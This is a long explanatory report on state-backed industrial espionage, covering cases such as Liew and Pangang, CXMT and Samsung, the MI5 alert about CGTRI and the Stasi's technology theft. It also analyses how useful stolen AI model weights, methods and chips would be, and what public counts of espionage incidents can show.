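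D'iu also allegedly searched online for employees' home addresses, including a senior executive's, and followed some employees from the office. On 3 September he followed a woman by car for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco, running a red light on the way. She called the police, and he gave up. Prosecutors say that after officers contacted him, he changed his car and telephone number and left for Nevada, but later returned and resumed his assignments.

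The FBI arrested D'iu on 30 October. At his home, agents found $18,000 in cash, false American identity papers and a notebook with employees' addresses, profiles and employment histories. He is charged with conspiracy to act as a foreign agent, acting as one without notifying the US attorney general, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud. The second charge carries up to ten years in prison. He was due in court on 24 November, and no plea appears to have been reported.

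Officials largely agree on what D'iu did, but there is less public evidence of who directed him. Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI counterintelligence official, said that the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded D'iu. The FBI's affidavit is more cautious. It says his Telegram contacts told him he was working for "the Motherland", and that the operation fits a pattern in which Russian intelligence uses hired outsiders. Anybody on Telegram can claim to speak for Russia, so prosecutors will need stronger evidence, such as payments or accounts that lead back to a Russian agency.

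Such a recruit would make sense for an intelligence service that considers its agents expendable. D'iu may not have known his contacts' real names, in which case his arrest would reveal little about them. But such a recruit is clumsier than a trained officer, who would probably not have asked for help on Facebook or chased an employee through a red light.

If the allegations are true, the operation served Russia's war in Ukraine more than Russian industry. The charges do not include theft of trade secrets, and the US attorney, Craig Missakian, said the aim was to "target and harass" employees. Photographs of laptop screens could still have exposed the company's technology.

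### What personal data and conversations are good for

A list of employees helps an intelligence service decide whom to approach. An employment history shows who worked on a project, who has recently left it and who might know a colleague of interest. Xu gave Ji Chaoqun names to research for much the same reason. In 2025 the US Department of Justice charged two Chinese citizens with acting for China, alleging that they had gathered information about US Navy personnel while trying to recruit service members.

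Personal details, such as the home town mentioned to the Google engineer, also make an approach more convincing. Someone who knows an employee's home address or favourite café can meet them outside the company's protection, and can use the address to frighten them. The woman D'iu allegedly followed had good reason to be afraid even if he learned nothing about her work.

Much of this information is public. D'iu allegedly found addresses through online searches, and many engineers publish their careers on LinkedIn. Following people can reveal details that may not be online, such as which car they drive and when they leave work. Unlike model weights or release plans, personal information can stay useful for years, because a person's relatives, home town and past employers rarely or never change.

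A recording of executives talking may reveal a failed experiment, a disagreement over strategy or a promising method before anyone writes it down. A few minutes of discussion about an algorithmic secret could matter more than thousands of ordinary files. The recording would also show who leads a project and who is unhappy with it, personal information that a recruiter wants. But most meetings contain little of value, and someone who understands the subject has to listen to them to find the useful parts.

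Speech is also harder to trace than files. A company can often compare a stolen document with the original and check who opened it, but there may be no record of which secret someone overheard. In the OpenAI case, investigators have the recorder, but they would need to decrypt its contents to know what it captured.

In the earlier Saudi case at Twitter, a jury did convict Ahmad Abouammo, and prosecutors accused a colleague of taking part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. That case has no known connection with Alfozan's. The personal data was about customers rather than engineers, but the case shows that a state will use a company's own staff to get such data. There is no comparable verdict about recorded conversations at an AI company.

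## Research grants, consultancies and hiring as ways to acquire know-how

A state can also pay for foreign know-how by funding research, hiring consultants, offering engineers professorships, buying stakes in start-ups or recruiting a rival's staff. These deals are usually ordinary, and the person supplying the knowledge may see nothing unusual in them. When one does break the law, it is generally because someone hid who was paying or sold material that belonged to someone else.

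### Research funding and the CGTRI alert

In an alert of 30 September 2026, MI5 named the funder as the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), which Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) describes as part of a state-owned conglomerate. MI5 says the more than 100 UK-linked academics involved worked on AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object). It also says the institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security and mainly exists to fund research that improves the ministry's technical ability to spy.

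The academics received research money, and some received honours, according to a Guardian report in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026). They could not easily see the ministry's interest. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that MI5 accepts that many of them acted in good faith and that some may not have known the institute was paying at all. This could happen if a British academic worked with a Chinese university whose own grant came from CGTRI. The UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) notes that the ultimate source of an overseas partner's money is very hard to trace.

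An academic who had no reason to suspect any of this probably committed no offence. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 covers conduct that a person knows, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to give a foreign intelligence service material help. Section 17 covers obtaining a material benefit from such a service. MI5's public alert made it much harder for anyone who keeps dealing with the institute to plead ignorance. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told universities to help their staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026).

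The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and urged British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation, AsiaOne reported. MI5 has not publicly said how it knows about the institute's ties to the ministry, so outsiders have to rely on its claim.

It is unclear how much Britain lost. If the academics published their results, the ministry and everyone else could have read them for free. A published method is not a trade secret, so paying for one is not economic espionage in the strict sense. Publication also helps defenders, because other researchers can learn what to look for from a paper on hiding data in pictures.

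A general AI paper that would have appeared anyway did Britain little harm, whoever funded it. But a funder chooses the research question, so the ministry may have gained a technique that nobody would otherwise have developed so soon. A funder may also see results months early, hear about failed experiments, receive working code and learn which academics are worth approaching again. The Guardian also reported that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. That would be a more definite loss, although the public does not know what the information was.

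### A consultancy and DuPont's white pigment

The best-documented consultancy case concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and the filling of Oreo biscuits. Since the 1940s the American company DuPont has made it by a chloride process, which is cheaper and cleaner than the sulphate process that Chinese plants used. DuPont's version could also use low-grade ore. In the early 1990s the Chinese government tried to buy the technology, but DuPont wanted $75 million for a licence, and China chose a process from the former Soviet Union instead. This history comes from the Ninth Circuit's appeal opinion in *United States v. Liew* (2017).

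Walter Liew was an American engineer who had designed a resin plant in China. At a banquet in 1991, senior Chinese officials thanked him for providing key technologies and gave him "directives" about what else he could contribute. He later received a list of tasks that included work on chloride-process titanium dioxide.

Liew did not have the technology, so he looked for people who did. In 1997 he met two retired DuPont engineers, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, and hired both as consultants. When they retired, each certified that he had returned DuPont's confidential material, and each agreed not to use or reveal it without permission. According to Liew, Spitler told him that a former employee was "a free man" five years after leaving, but the agreement, as the court describes it, had no such time limit.

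In 2004 Liew wrote to the chairman of Pangang, a state-owned Chinese group, claiming "mastery of the complete DuPont way" of making the pigment. He added that DuPont's technology was "absolutely not transferable" but that his own company could transfer its technology without raising any intellectual property issues, an apparent contradiction that a careful buyer would have questioned.

Pangang signed a $6.18 million contract in November 2005 to convert an existing plant, and a $17.8 million contract in May 2009 for a new one in Chongqing. Together they came to about a third of what DuPont had asked for a licence in the early 1990s, though the licence might have covered different things. None of the seven to ten employees Liew hired for the first project had worked with titanium dioxide. Maegerle, whom Liew paid $370,000 between 2004 and 2011, was the expert. He supplied details of DuPont's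 plant in Taiwan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals And Company Found Guilty Of Conspiracy To Sell Trade Secrets*. Liew and his wife received millions, which went through Singapore into Chinese bank accounts held by her relatives.

Officially, Pangang was buying engineering services. In 2009, two consulting firms it had hired to review the Chongqing project concluded that the technology came from DuPont and recommended that Pangang seek legal advice, but the work continued. Pangang's staff may also have asked for secrets more directly. Tze Chao, a former DuPont engineer who pleaded guilty in 2012, stated that Pangang employees had "overtly appealed to my Chinese ethnicity" when asking for them, according to Industry Sourcing's *Economic spying case over China chemical grows*.

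Retired engineers may lawfully work as consultants, and the trial judge told the jury that an employee's personal skills, talents and abilities are not trade secrets. Maegerle could have sold his general understanding of how such plants work. But a novel combination of facts can be a trade secret even if each fact is public. Liew argued that patents and textbooks had already disclosed the process. The appeal judges said prosecutors had adequately shown that those sources were not enough to recreate a plant, Courthouse News reported.

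A jury convicted Liew, his company and Maegerle in 2014. In 2017 the appeal court let the espionage and trade-secret convictions of Liew and his company stand but overturned convictions for obstructing justice and witness tampering. It sent the case back for resentencing and told the trial judge to check whether the FBI's rough notes of interviews with Spitler, who had died before he could plead guilty, contained anything that might have changed the verdict.

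### How the Pangang case ended

The Justice Department charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012, in its first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act. The companies spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served the summonses. They then claimed immunity as arms of a foreign state, and lost that argument in 2021 and 2025. Their trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the department asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same charges again, and the judge agreed that day. The department gave no reason, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

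Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that defended Pangang, attributes the dismissal to its cross-examination of the government's witnesses and to earlier rulings that narrowed the case, though it has an obvious interest in that explanation. Prosecutors had also disclosed FBI interview notes late, after saying none existed. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026), called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but warned against assuming it caused the dismissal. He also saw no reason to think the Justice Department was losing interest in such cases. The age of the evidence can't have helped the prosecution, since some of the events were more than 30 years old.

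No jury decided whether the Pangang companies knew they were buying stolen secrets. The dismissal does not undo Liew's convictions, and the 2009 consultants' report remains good evidence that somebody had warned the buyer. A Pangang company now makes titanium dioxide by the chloride process, according to a competitor's filing in Australia, Tronox's *Submission concerning exporter questionnaire responses* (2026), but that does not establish where the company's technology came from.

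### From Avago and Skyworks to Tianjin University

A university can offer an engineer a respectable career, which a consultancy can't. Wei Pang and Hao Zhang met as doctoral students in California, where the US military's research agency funded their work on a type of radio filter that mobile phones use to separate one frequency band from its neighbours. In about 2005 Pang joined Avago, one of the leading makers of these filters, and Zhang joined its competitor Skyworks.

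US prosecutors alleged that Pang, Zhang and several associates began looking in 2006 and 2007 for a Chinese university to back a filter business. In 2008 officials from Tianjin University flew to San Jose to meet them, and the university agreed to support a factory. Pang and Zhang stayed in their American jobs until mid-2009, then resigned at the same time and became full professors at Tianjin. The university later formed a company with them, ROFS Microsystem, to mass-produce filters. Prosecutors said the group also used a Cayman Islands shell company, Novana, to help disguise where the technology had come from.

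The university gave the group posts, a laboratory and money, and in return gained people who could make a difficult component. Prosecutors alleged that the group had also taken manufacturing recipes, source code and design layouts, and shared them with people at the university.

The FBI arrested Zhang in 2015 when he flew to Los Angeles for a conference. In 2020 a judge sitting without a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. He was the only one of the six defendants to stand trial, so no court has tested the charges against the others.

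Officials at Tianjin University, a public institution, negotiated directly with the engineers, so they were more closely involved than the local governments that financed Xiaorong You or Xiaoqing Zheng. It is less clear what the officials expected to receive. Zhang's earlier suggestion that he stay in America long enough to "master the technology" fits a plan to steal, but honest engineers also become worth hiring by mastering a technology at work.

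### What investors can learn from a start-up

An investor usually asks to examine a start-up before buying a share. The founders may share documents covering the product's design, its costs, its customers and the plans for the next two years. At an AI company, an investor might reasonably ask how much computing power a training run needs, where the data comes from and which engineers would be hardest to replace. After investing, the investor may get a seat on the board and regular reports.

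All of this is normal, and founders who need money have a strong incentive to be open. A hostile investor would most likely hide the source of its money. A fund with an American or British name may have backers abroad whom the founders never meet. An investor can also ask its questions and then decline to invest. A confidentiality agreement may forbid it to use what it learned, but the start-up would struggle to prove a breach.

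In 2023 Ken McCallum said that MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese firms consider or attempt to gain access to sensitive British technology through investment, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. That total includes firms that only considered it, and does not show how many succeeded. Ordinary investment is far more common. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), a study for the Pentagon's innovation unit, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh estimated that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017, though most of those investors were presumably seeking a profit.

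Governments have tightened the rules since then. A 2018 American law lets officials review even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology, if the stake brings a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. Britain requires investors to notify the government before they take more than 25 per cent of a company in certain fields, including AI. These rules apply to investments, so they do little to stop a prospective investor from reading a company's documents and then deciding not to invest.

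### Recruiting a team

One engineer rarely knows a whole chip-making process, so a company trying to catch up may recruit several who know different parts of it. The best-known cases involve ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory-chip maker founded in 2016 with local government money. South Korean prosecutors said that a former Samsung manager named Kim joined CXMT and recruited about 20 engineers from Samsung and related firms. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison for leaking Samsung's process for 18-nanometre memory chips.

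That December, prosecutors charged ten people, including a former Samsung executive, over a wider effort to supply CXMT with technology that Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing. They allege that one researcher copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook before leaving. Copying by hand is slow, but it leaves no record of a download. Recruits also allegedly joined through front companies to hide where they were going.

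CXMT gave the recruits much higher pay and gained people who had already built such a production line. If the allegation about the notebook is true, it also gained something the researcher had no right to take. CXMT also lawfully acquired a large archive of technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory-chip maker, so it is hard to say how much of its progress came from Samsung. Local government money gave the state an interest in CXMT's success, but a private company in the same position would have had just as much reason to hire these people.

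Taiwan goes further than most governments by restricting recruitment itself. Chinese chip companies need permission to operate there, and in March 2025 investigators accused SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of using a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese business and hire engineers. The alleged offence was hiding the real employer, so investigators did not have to show that any engineer had taken a secret.

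### The case for letting engineers move

Engineers spread knowledge when they change jobs, and many economists think this is good. California has long refused to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where such agreements were enforceable. Companies lost know-how when people left but gained it when they hired, and new firms could form quickly. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer's *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) found that employees in the region's computer industry changed jobs unusually often. That fits Gilson's argument, but it does not prove that the law was the reason or that the movement caused the region's success.

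The argument for letting engineers change employers freely is weaker when they go abroad. A Californian company that loses an engineer to a neighbour can hire one from another company, and both engineers still work in the state. If a team leaves Samsung for CXMT, South Korea may get nothing back. But countries that attract foreign talent benefit from the same freedom, and American AI companies employ many researchers who grew up and studied in China. Restrictions that made those researchers feel like suspects could harm the United States more than they helped it.

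Samsung itself benefited from this kind of movement when it was catching up. In the 1980s it licensed a memory-chip design from the American company Micron, and Japanese engineers later flew to South Korea at weekends to advise it, often without telling their employers.

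## What it takes to turn stolen secrets into working technology

Engineers who move from one company to another can explain what the documents leave out. If a state gets only the documents, its officials have to sort and translate them and get them to somebody who can use them. Engineers then have to fill the gaps, find equipment and materials, and make the technology work. East Germany left unusually good records of this process, because the database in which its foreign intelligence service logged stolen technology survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

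### From delivery to production

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, logged 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from its sources in the West between 1968 and 1989, according to the working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017). From 1980, evaluators graded many items for quality, rating only 2.8 per cent of those as very valuable and about two-thirds as average. A useful document can sit unread among thousands of others without evaluators who know the field well enough to recognise the one important page in a file and translators who know its vocabulary.

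The stolen material must next reach someone who can use it. If a factory requested it, the user is already known, which was a strength of the Soviet requirements system. East German companies also submitted wish-lists, and the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena had its own Stasi branch office. But secrecy makes stolen material harder to use. An engineer who isn't allowed to know where a drawing came from cannot easily ask the source why a dimension changed, or discuss it with colleagues elsewhere. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, argued that high-tech espionage ultimately failed in East Germany because its secrecy clashed with the openness that research needs.

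Stolen material is rarely complete. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, with a target date of 1987. The relevant deliveries came between May and September 1988. They included a sample chip and information on making such circuits, but the request was recorded as only partly met. Engineers who have a sample still have to find out by experiment how to make it.

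States that steal technology also need machines and materials to use it, which Western export controls kept from East Germany. In March 1985 Gerhardt Ronneberger, a trade official who worked for the Stasi, collected 3,000 semiconductors and a computer monitor from a West German businessman for 60,000 marks, as Zatlin (2008) recounts in *Out of Sight*. Smuggling on this scale can supply a laboratory, but a factory needs a steady supply of pure chemicals and spare parts, and someone who can repair the machines.

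Even a well-equipped factory may fail to make copies reliably and in large numbers. East Germany showed off its own 1-megabit chip in September 1988 but never mass-produced it. Three years earlier, Ronneberger had negotiated to buy about 50,000 simpler chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which agreed to print an East German company's name on them. They cost roughly half as much as East German chips, but one of his colleagues let slip that the deal's main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo". Ronneberger also obtained chip designs from Toshiba. Zatlin concludes that even these successes did not help East Germany narrow the technological gap.

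By the time a copy works, the original's maker has usually developed something newer, so the copier has to improve the copy or steal again. Improving it takes much the same skill as original research. The Soviet Union often failed to make such improvements, and its acquisitions led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

### How much East Germany gained

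Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the Stasi database to estimate whether the espionage as a whole raised productivity. They matched the database's most common keywords to industries to assign 151,627 items to at least one of 16 sectors. About two-thirds of these concerned computers and electronics. They also calculated each sector's total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

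They then compared how much information a sector received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. In the 2017 version, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation, a typical difference between sectors or periods) narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, put West German productivity in 1989 at about 2.9 times the East German level. Together, these figures imply that East German productivity was about 35 per cent of the West German level and would have been about 30 per cent without espionage. The American Economic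 Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year.

This was a large return for an intelligence service. Its last head put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks, probably excluding salaries. But for the economy as a whole, espionage closed only about five points of a 70-point gap. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimate in the 2017 version was about 6 per cent, less than half the published figure.

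East Germany's computer and electronics sector received the most stolen information but still fell further behind. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. It would have reached 6.6 times without espionage, according to the 2017 estimate. Zatlin's account of failure is therefore compatible with the economists' finding of a benefit, because the gap grew more slowly with the stolen technology but still grew.

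A link between espionage and productivity does not prove that one caused the other. The Stasi may have sent more informants into industries it expected to catch up anyway, or into those it expected to fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson allowed for each sector's usual trend, its existing gap and the number of patent applications in both countries. They also ran two tests based on the informants' careers. In one, they relied on people who were already reporting in 1970, since the Stasi could not have placed them to suit its later priorities. In the other, they examined what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, for example because they retired or lost their jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate, although the differences were not statistically significant.

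East German espionage had no clear effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the Stasi's information. It also did not measurably change West Germany's own productivity, so the gap between East and West Germany narrowed because East Germany improved.

These tests make it likely that espionage caused at least some of the improvement. But 16 sectors is a small sample, and researchers had to reconstruct East German output from the prices of a planned economy. West German counterintelligence may also have caught more informants in the industries that were advancing fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of losing them.

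A few items seem to have produced most of the benefit. Those graded very valuable had by far the largest effect, while Glitz and Meyersson could detect no effect from the average ones. Items graded low also appeared to help, which is hard to explain and is a reason for some caution about the grades. Espionage was most useful where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the widest gap, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, presumably because East German engineers could not use what they received.

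Stolen technology also seems to have displaced domestic research. East German sectors that received more information filed fewer patent applications over the next three years. In the paper's 2017 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in information was associated with a fall in applications equal to about half the average East German rate. Managers may have cut research because copying was cheaper, though engineers working on copies would also have had less to patent. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

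### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known sceptical argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that bomb design depends on skills people learn from experience and from one another, so if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

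In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the bomb still took four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that this was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the original project.

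But the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. More importantly, the American timetable cannot show how long the Soviet project would have taken without Fuchs. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949, without intelligence from the American project. If so, espionage saved two or three years. Copying the American design did not stop Soviet designers from learning to improve on it. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own.

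Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes weapons designers who struggled even though they did not have to rely on stolen information or work in a ruined economy. In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed. Trying new designs and materials made the job harder, but the designers also lacked the experience to judge which changes would work.

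Pakistan's nuclear programme offers evidence for both sides. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis thinks this hardly sped up its work on a bomb. Yet stolen information clearly helped Pakistan to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry, took home designs and the names of suppliers in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan was enriching small amounts of uranium by 1978. The suppliers' names may have been as valuable as the designs, because Pakistan could buy parts it could not yet make.

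Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a state down but doesn't stop it. These cases fit that conclusion better than the idea that theft is useless. A state can also hire the experience it lacks, and Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

Skills can also become easier to transfer over time. Dennis writes that copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Someone who steals a difficult method may therefore be able to use it a few years later, when a company sells equipment that does the hard part.

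### Copying modern weapons

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that copying has become harder as weapons have grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but China has struggled to match American fighter aircraft. The paper concludes that imitation no longer saves time or money.

Small faults are one reason advanced technology is hard to copy. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would have 5,900 defects, any of which might make an aircraft unreliable. An imitator who writes new software has to find and fix its defects. This matters less to a thief who takes the finished code, because the original engineers have already fixed many of them.

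Engines are a better example, because a factory has to make every part correctly. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and that China lagged in engine technology. Xu Yanjun's detailed questions about GE's fan blades suggest that Chinese engineers were still missing something after years of effort.

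Robert Farley, who writes on military affairs, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments impose legal restrictions because technical barriers alone are not high enough. Some of China's lag may therefore come from export controls and intellectual property law, which limited what its companies could buy. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it bought and some stolen. On this view, stolen designs become more useful to a country as its manufacturing improves.

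China's J-20 stealth fighter first entered service with Russian engines, but China has since fitted its own. That weakens the claim that China cannot catch up, but it does not show how much espionage helped, because China also spent heavily on engine research.

Evidence on the wider Chinese economy is limited. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied Chinese exports in industries where suspected spies for China had targeted American companies. Exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain after ten years. This suggests Chinese companies struggled to use what they obtained. But in industries where the attempted theft had failed, Chinese exports rose, so other differences between industries may distort the comparison. Export data would also miss any technology that China used only in its own weapons.

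### What a thief could do with each AI secret

In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China, and silk factories soon appeared across the eastern Mediterranean. The worms produced the thread, so nobody there had to know how to make it. Model weights are the closest equivalent in AI, because a copy of the file contains the results of training, so the thief doesn't need to understand how the developer achieved them.

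The thief still needs chips to run the model. Three terabytes of weights would fit into the memory of 24 Nvidia H200 chips, or three ordinary eight-chip servers, with a little room left for the model's working memory. Many companies and universities could afford that. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, would take far more chips. The thief also needs software that matches the model's structure. Free programs can run common designs, but engineers might have to reconstruct the code for an unusual one. If the weights are encrypted, the thief needs the key as well. To train a successor, the thief would also need the developer's data and methods, or equally good ones.

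A laboratory that already trains large models could begin testing a stolen training method, such as a better order for the training data, the same day. It would still have to experiment, partly because a trick that helps a small model can fail on a large one. A laboratory with few chips would benefit less because it could not run many tests. Reports of failed experiments can also help a rival avoid repeating them.

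Rivals often work out such methods without stealing them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several mathematics and coding tests, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Competitors already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, just as other countries learned from the first atomic explosions that a bomb was possible.

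The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with published weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. This suggests that a thief who takes one method would often gain only months. The gain could be larger, because the estimate reflects every way that abilities spread, including distillation and possibly theft, and independent discovery alone may be slower. The estimate also covers only what the leading companies had released, and their unreleased methods may be further ahead.

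Training data is fairly easy to reuse. Another company can clean a set of expert examples, reformat it and train on it. Human ratings of one model's answers may transfer less well, because a different model makes different mistakes. Release plans and prices need no engineering, and an experienced contractor could follow most data-centre drawings.

Operating the computers is harder to copy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers have to notice each fault, replace or bypass the broken part and restart without losing much work. A written guide helps, and Meta published much of what it learned, but recognising a new fault on different equipment takes practice. Software increasingly handles the routine faults.

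Engineers fit a chip's physical layout to one factory's process. If someone stole the files for a chip that TSMC makes, engineers would have to redo much of the layout before another manufacturer could make it. A less advanced factory might only be able to make a slower chip that uses more power. The general architecture would transfer more easily, and could save a competing design team from trying approaches that do not work.

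A manufacturing process is probably the hardest of these secrets to use. Its settings apply to particular machines and materials, and export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. Even with the same machines, a factory usually has to make many faulty chips before its engineers learn what causes the defects. So CXMT's recruits from Samsung were probably more useful to it than any copied notes.

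## What the counts and loss estimates can show

The Stasi's database lets researchers count what East Germany's spies delivered. No such archive is open for today's espionage, so the public figures come from defenders, who can count only the approaches, investigations and cases they know about. The best-known estimates of the money lost are not based on counts.

### Suspicious contacts at American defence contractors

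The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees the companies and universities that the government has cleared to do classified work. They must report suspicious contacts to the agency, such as an odd request for technical data or a job application that seems designed to get someone near a weapons project. In its September 2026 report, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, DCSA counted more than 22,000 reports of such contacts, almost a third fewer than the roughly 32,000 in the previous edition. But the number of incidents its analysts identified as foreign attempts to collect information or technology rose by about 7 per cent, from more than 2,700 to roughly 2,900.

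This is possible because different people produce the two numbers. An employee or security officer decides whether to file a report, and an analyst later decides whether a foreign collector was probably behind the contact. If contractors stopped forwarding 10,000 mass-mailed sales pitches that analysts always dismissed, reports would fall by 10,000 and incidents would not change. The share of reports that became incidents rose from about 8 to 13 per cent, which fits that explanation. The rise could also mean that analysts had become more willing to suspect a foreign service, or that approaches had increased while employees had become worse at noticing them. Duplicates can also inflate the number of reports, since one résumé sent to 40 contractors could produce 40 reports.

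A high number of reports can be a good sign. DCSA's *FY19 Annual Targeting US Technologies* says each report also marks a success for the security staff who spotted the contact. The yearly totals have not moved steadily either. The agency received nearly 24,000 reports in fiscal year 2021, according to HSToday, so the latest total is close to that level and 32,000 may have been the unusual figure.

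Officials have also described the filtered number in different ways. Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* quotes a DCSA official, Redding, as saying in 2025 that 30,000 contacts a year yielded "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports". DVIDS, the US military's media service, gave 3,000 to 4,000 "serious" reports out of more than 32,000. The agency's own publication gave more than 2,700 incidents "identified as foreign collection". These may be three separate standards, but the counts range from about 2,700 to 5,000, so the latest rise of about 200 incidents is too small to show that spying increased.

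DCSA also monitors some contractors more closely than others, and sites that inspectors rarely visit may well report less. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency carries out less than 40 per cent of its required inspections of contractor sites, and that its computer system is poorly equipped to reveal regional trends.

In January 2026 the agency published a breakdown of the previous edition's incidents by method. Résumés sent to cleared companies made up 28 per cent, approaches to experts, including offers of paid consultancy, 21 per cent, and the exploitation of business dealings 16 per cent. DCSA (2026) called this a "significant shift toward human-focused tactics" over purely technical attacks, but the announcement gave no earlier percentages for comparison, so the figures do not establish a shift. They also overrepresent methods that contractors can see, such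 as résumés, because intrusions that go unnoticed are never reported. Résumés' 28 per cent share of attempts need not match their share of losses, since most suspicious ones are presumably rejected.

The same announcement attributed 43 per cent of incidents to East Asia and the Pacific. That region includes China and North Korea, but also Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the figure doesn't measure China's share.

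These figures include AI companies only if they hold a clearance, and count them alongside shipbuilders, aircraft makers and university laboratories. An approach to a researcher at an AI start-up with no classified contracts would normally not appear.

### The MI5 and FBI totals

MI5's figure of more than 20,000 people approached online in Britain, which Ken McCallum gave in October 2023, is a running total. In 2021 MI5 had reported at least 10,000 approaches over five years by fake profiles linked to hostile states in general. The 2023 figure referred to China, so the two figures don't show that approaches doubled. Between the two announcements MI5 also ran a campaign urging people to report such profiles, which would raise the count even if the number of approaches stayed the same.

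The total doesn't show how many people replied or how many supplied anything useful. One recruiter with a fake profile can easily write to thousands of people. The total also excludes approaches made in person and online approaches that targets mistook for real job offers and never reported.

The FBI usually gives a rate. Christopher Wray, then its director, said in January 2022 that the bureau was opening a case to counter Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours, and that it had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. Redding used the same interval in 2025, but for espionage cases in general. That interval amounts to about 730 new cases a year. Either the number of China-related cases had fallen, or other countries accounted for very few cases, or people kept repeating the figure because it was memorable.

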